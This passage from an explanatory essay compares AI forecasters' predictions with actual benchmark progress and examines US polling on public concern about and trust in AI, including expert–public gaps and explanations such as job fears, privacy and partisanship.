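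One reason he gives is that when progress is multiplicative, a rise from 2% to 4% on a test is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees scores of 2%, 4% and 8% and adds another four points will expect 12% next, but another doubling gives 16%, and then 32%. Low scores on a hard test can therefore look like failure until shortly before the test becomes easy.

Some forecasts were too optimistic. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described extremely fast progress. Two members of the project behind it, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that actual progress was about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75%. Todd thinks he may also have been too optimistic in forecasting $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026, though he still considers it within his margin of uncertainty.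 He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth.

Forecasters' errors were thus largest for test scores and smallest for the wider economy. Someone who judged AI by changes in ordinary life would have had less reason to be surprised than someone who followed the scores. *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes the technology as underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in its trajectory, and both can be accurate.

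The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that repeatedly asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for predictions. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey from 20 April to 11 May. When the survey began, METR's time horizon stood at 1.5 hours. The median member of the public expected it to reach three hours by the end of the year, and the median expert expected 3.4. On 8 May, less than three weeks after the survey began, METR published a result of three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, already above the public's year-end forecast.

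Because the panel surveys the same people repeatedly, it can show whether they changed their minds. In the summer of 2025 and again in this survey, respondents rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where 7 is the technology of a decade (such as credit cards), 8 that of a century (electricity) and 9 that of a millennium (agriculture). The average rose most among superforecasters, from 7.50 to 7.89. It rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and only from 7.18 to 7.25 among the public, whose expectations had been the lowest to begin with.

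Even after revising their forecasts, the specialists still gave some distant dates. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and expected this in 2050 if it happened by then. The median superforecaster said 2047. The institute's definition requires AI to outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. A forecaster who expects AI to do brilliant mathematics soon can therefore still give a late date for AGI, because AI may take longer to meet that standard in another occupation. The forecasting record is a reason to suspect that these dates are too late, but none of the forecasts in Todd's comparison tested anything as broad as this definition.

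### Concern and trust beside the test scores

The table sets American polls next to the highest scores public at the time. Records can only rise, so the record at the time of a poll was at least as high as any earlier one and no higher than any later one. The last row leaves out the FrontierMath score of 94%, reached by September 2026, because it may have come after that month's poll.

| Poll | Concern | Trusted AI's information most or almost all of the time | Best FrontierMath score | METR's time horizon |
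|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, April 2025 | 44% expected more harm than good | about 21% | 40% or less | 1.5 hours or less |
| Pew, June 2025 | 50% more concerned than excited | – | 40% or less | 1.5 hours or less |
| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | 55% expected more harm than good | 21% | 40% or more | 1.5 hours or less |
| Pew, June 2026 | 52% more concerned than excited | – | 40% or more | 3.1 hours or more |
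| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 53% expected more harm than good | – | 40% or more | 3.1 hours or more |

Pew's figure for public concern rose by only two points in a year in which the time horizon at least doubled. This is compatible with either no link between capability and concern or a weak one. If each doubling added one point to concern, Pew would have found a similarly small rise. With samples of 3,500 to 5,000 people, chance alone could produce a two-point change, and it could also hide a true rise of about four points.

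A flat total in any series of cross-sectional surveys can also result from opposite reactions that cancel out, such as relief at better answers and alarm at automated jobs. People may also respond late, because they form their views when a new ability reaches their own office or phone, which can be long after a laboratory publishes a score.

A steep rise in concern would not have proved that capability caused it either. AI's scores rose throughout this period, but so did news coverage, AI companies' revenue and the number of users, and a handful of polls can't separate their effects. The best sign in Pew's series that attitudes respond to capability is its only large jump, which followed ChatGPT's release, but that is a single event, and few people had tried ChatGPT by then.

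Comparisons between countries help a little, because people in many of them can use much the same AI models. Faverio and Kikuchi (2026), in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*, note that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed than in the United States. Differences in the models' ability can hardly explain this, so something else must account for much of the US level of concern, even if capability affects how that level changes over time.

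Trust in AI's information stayed flat in the Quinnipiac polls, although it should follow capability more closely than concern does, since it is supposed to depend on whether the answers are right. In March 2026, 27% of adults said you can hardly ever trust AI's information. In the check of Google's AI Overviews, the cited pages supported 89% of the claims. If respondents meant that AI is hardly ever right, they were too pessimistic about tools of this kind. But some may have meant that they would hardly ever act on an answer without checking it, which would be reasonable for a medical question even if the tools were much more accurate.

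### Experts approve more but trust no more

Experts approve of AI more than other people do, as we would expect if approval depended on understanding what AI can do. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares 5,410 adults with 1,013 people who had written or presented work at AI conferences, all surveyed in the second half of 2024.

| | Experts | Public |
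|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| Expect AI to benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| Expect fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

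Experts were far more positive than the public about AI's effects, but they were at least as worried about its errors and had almost as little confidence in the companies. Their approval evidently did not come from a belief that AI is reliable or that the companies can be trusted with it. Most experts expected to gain from AI themselves, compared with only a quarter of the public, and many earn their living from it.

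Experts also disagreed with one another, though they presumably know equally well what AI can do. Among the men, 63% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of the women. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies, compared with 39% of experts who worked in companies.

The public was less worried than experts about job losses in at least one occupation. Only 33% of the public expected fewer truck drivers, compared with 62% of experts, perhaps because the public expected less of self-driving vehicles.

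In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey the gap was much narrower, with 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public expecting AI to have a positive effect on the country. But its public sample consists of people who answer long series of forecasting questions. In Pew's random sample that February, only 16% expected a positive effect on society, while 40% expected a negative one, as Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026) reports. The public has therefore probably not moved that far towards the experts.

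### Other explanations for low approval

Pew's comparison weakens two popular explanations for disapproval of AI, distrust of companies and worry about uneven reliability. In the Anthropic Public Record, only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to decide how the technology develops, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. But the experts in Pew's survey distrusted companies almost as much as the public did, and had similar worries about reliability, yet still expected AI to do good. Either concern may lower approval among people who expect no offsetting benefit, but neither is enough by itself to make a person disapprove.

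Uneven reliability better explains low trust. A user who has seen a chatbot solve a hard problem and then invent a reference can't easily tell which kind of answer will come next, and a higher average score doesn't help much. Among the Claude users Anthropic interviewed, however, overall opinion of AI depended more on worries about jobs and the economy than on reliability.

Fear for jobs is the strongest of the explanations. In the Anthropic Public Record, 64% of Americans worried about job loss, making it the most common fear nationally and in every state. This worry rose with education and was nearly ten points higher among people with postgraduate degrees than among those who had not gone beyond high school. That fits the view that people worry where AI is most capable, since more educated workers do more of the office work it can now help with.

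The evidence is more mixed on whether people who use AI more worry less about their jobs. Among people who used AI at work every day, 54% worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who never used it. But Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) found that Claude users who reported the largest gains in speed were more worried about displacement. In the Economic Index Survey, however, people who handed the most work to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job security.

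These findings may describe different people. An employee who now finishes a day's work by noon has reason to wonder whether the company needs as many people. A manager or business owner who hands the same work to AI may see a lower wage bill. Managers made up 23% of the Economic Index Survey's respondents, compared with 7% of American workers. People who were already optimistic about AI may also delegate more to it. Anthropic's results barely changed when it adjusted for how long people had used Claude, but length of use is a rough measure of enthusiasm.

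Worry about privacy probably contributes to low approval, too. In the Anthropic Public Record, 56% wanted the government to do more than a minimal amount about privacy, a higher share than for any of the other seven areas in the survey. A better model doesn't reassure people about who keeps their conversations, so privacy could explain why approval stays low while scores rise. It explains a rise in concern about AI less well, unless people have become more worried about privacy, and the survey can't show whether they have because it gives figures for only one date.

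Partisanship affects who is worried about AI more than how many people are. According to *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), Republicans had been the more concerned party since 2021, but by June 2025 the two were about level, at 50% and 51%. A year later, Democrats were more concerned, by 56% to 49%. The total hardly changed during this shift. People may judge AI partly by who holds power, but partisanship can't explain why about half of each party is worried.

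Perhaps many people have never used a good model. That would explain why the public reports smaller time savings than Anthropic's staff, and why Woolf and the Maryland professor changed their minds only after trying newer tools. None of these surveys covered which model people had in mind or whether they paid for it, so the explanation remains largely untested. It also doesn't easily explain why young adults, who use AI the most, are gloomy about its effect on society. Better models might convince more people that AI works, but they wouldn't necessarily approve of it.

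Some fears would grow as models improve. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told Robert Wiblin in a September 2025 interview that Americans fear AI will weaken basic human abilities and escape control. In the Anthropic Public Record, 56% worried that people would become unable to think for themselves. Only about a fifth of them would feel much disruption if AI disappeared tomorrow, compared with about a third of those who didn't have this worry. The worried group seems mostly afraid of what may happen later or to other people.

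### Should approval follow capability?

There is a good case that attitudes should follow what AI can measurably do. Someone who opposes an AI tool because it makes mistakes ought to become less opposed when careful tests show that it makes fewer mistakes than a person. If they don't, they probably have another objection, and it would be more useful to state that one. Disapproval also has drawbacks, since the same abilities that threaten jobs may help cure diseases, the public's greatest hope for AI. In the Anthropic Public Record, 48% named curing diseases such as cancer among their top three hopes.

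But greater ability also makes a system more useful to people one distrusts, and more damaging if it fails or escapes control. A simple formula shows how two people can agree about AI's abilities and react in opposite ways. Let c be how much AI can do, p the chance that a person shares in the benefits, G the size of those benefits, q the chance that AI harms the person, and L the size of that harm. The value they should expect from AI is

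c × (pG − qL).

Suppose an office worker sees a 60% chance of a benefit worth 1 and a 20% chance of losing their job, a loss of 4. The bracket is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so every improvement in AI makes the worker's prospects worse. A colleague who puts the chance of job loss at 10% gets 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 and should welcome the same improvements. Capability tests can't settle their disagreement, because they measure only c and the disagreement is about jobs and who gets the benefits.

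The formula is too simple because the probabilities p and q can change as AI improves. Better reliability reduces harmful mistakes, but AI may also become harder to supervise as it grows more capable. People should also revise these probabilities as evidence comes in. The forecasters who expected no large effect on employment by now were right, which should reassure someone who expected mass unemployment by 2026. It is less reassuring about 2030, because forecasters have badly underestimated the technology itself.

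Many people appreciate AI tools and worry about them at the same time. Anthropic quotes an Israeli lawyer who saves time by having AI review contracts and wonders, "am I losing my ability to read by myself?" If the AI got better at reviewing contracts, it would save the lawyer more time but also give the lawyer more reason to worry.

People who approve of AI don't necessarily want it controlled less. In late 2025, about 6% of Americans used AI every day both at work and in their personal lives. They were less worried than the public about every harm in the Anthropic Public Record and more trusting of every institution, including AI companies. Yet 74% of them wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, compared with 71% of the public overall.
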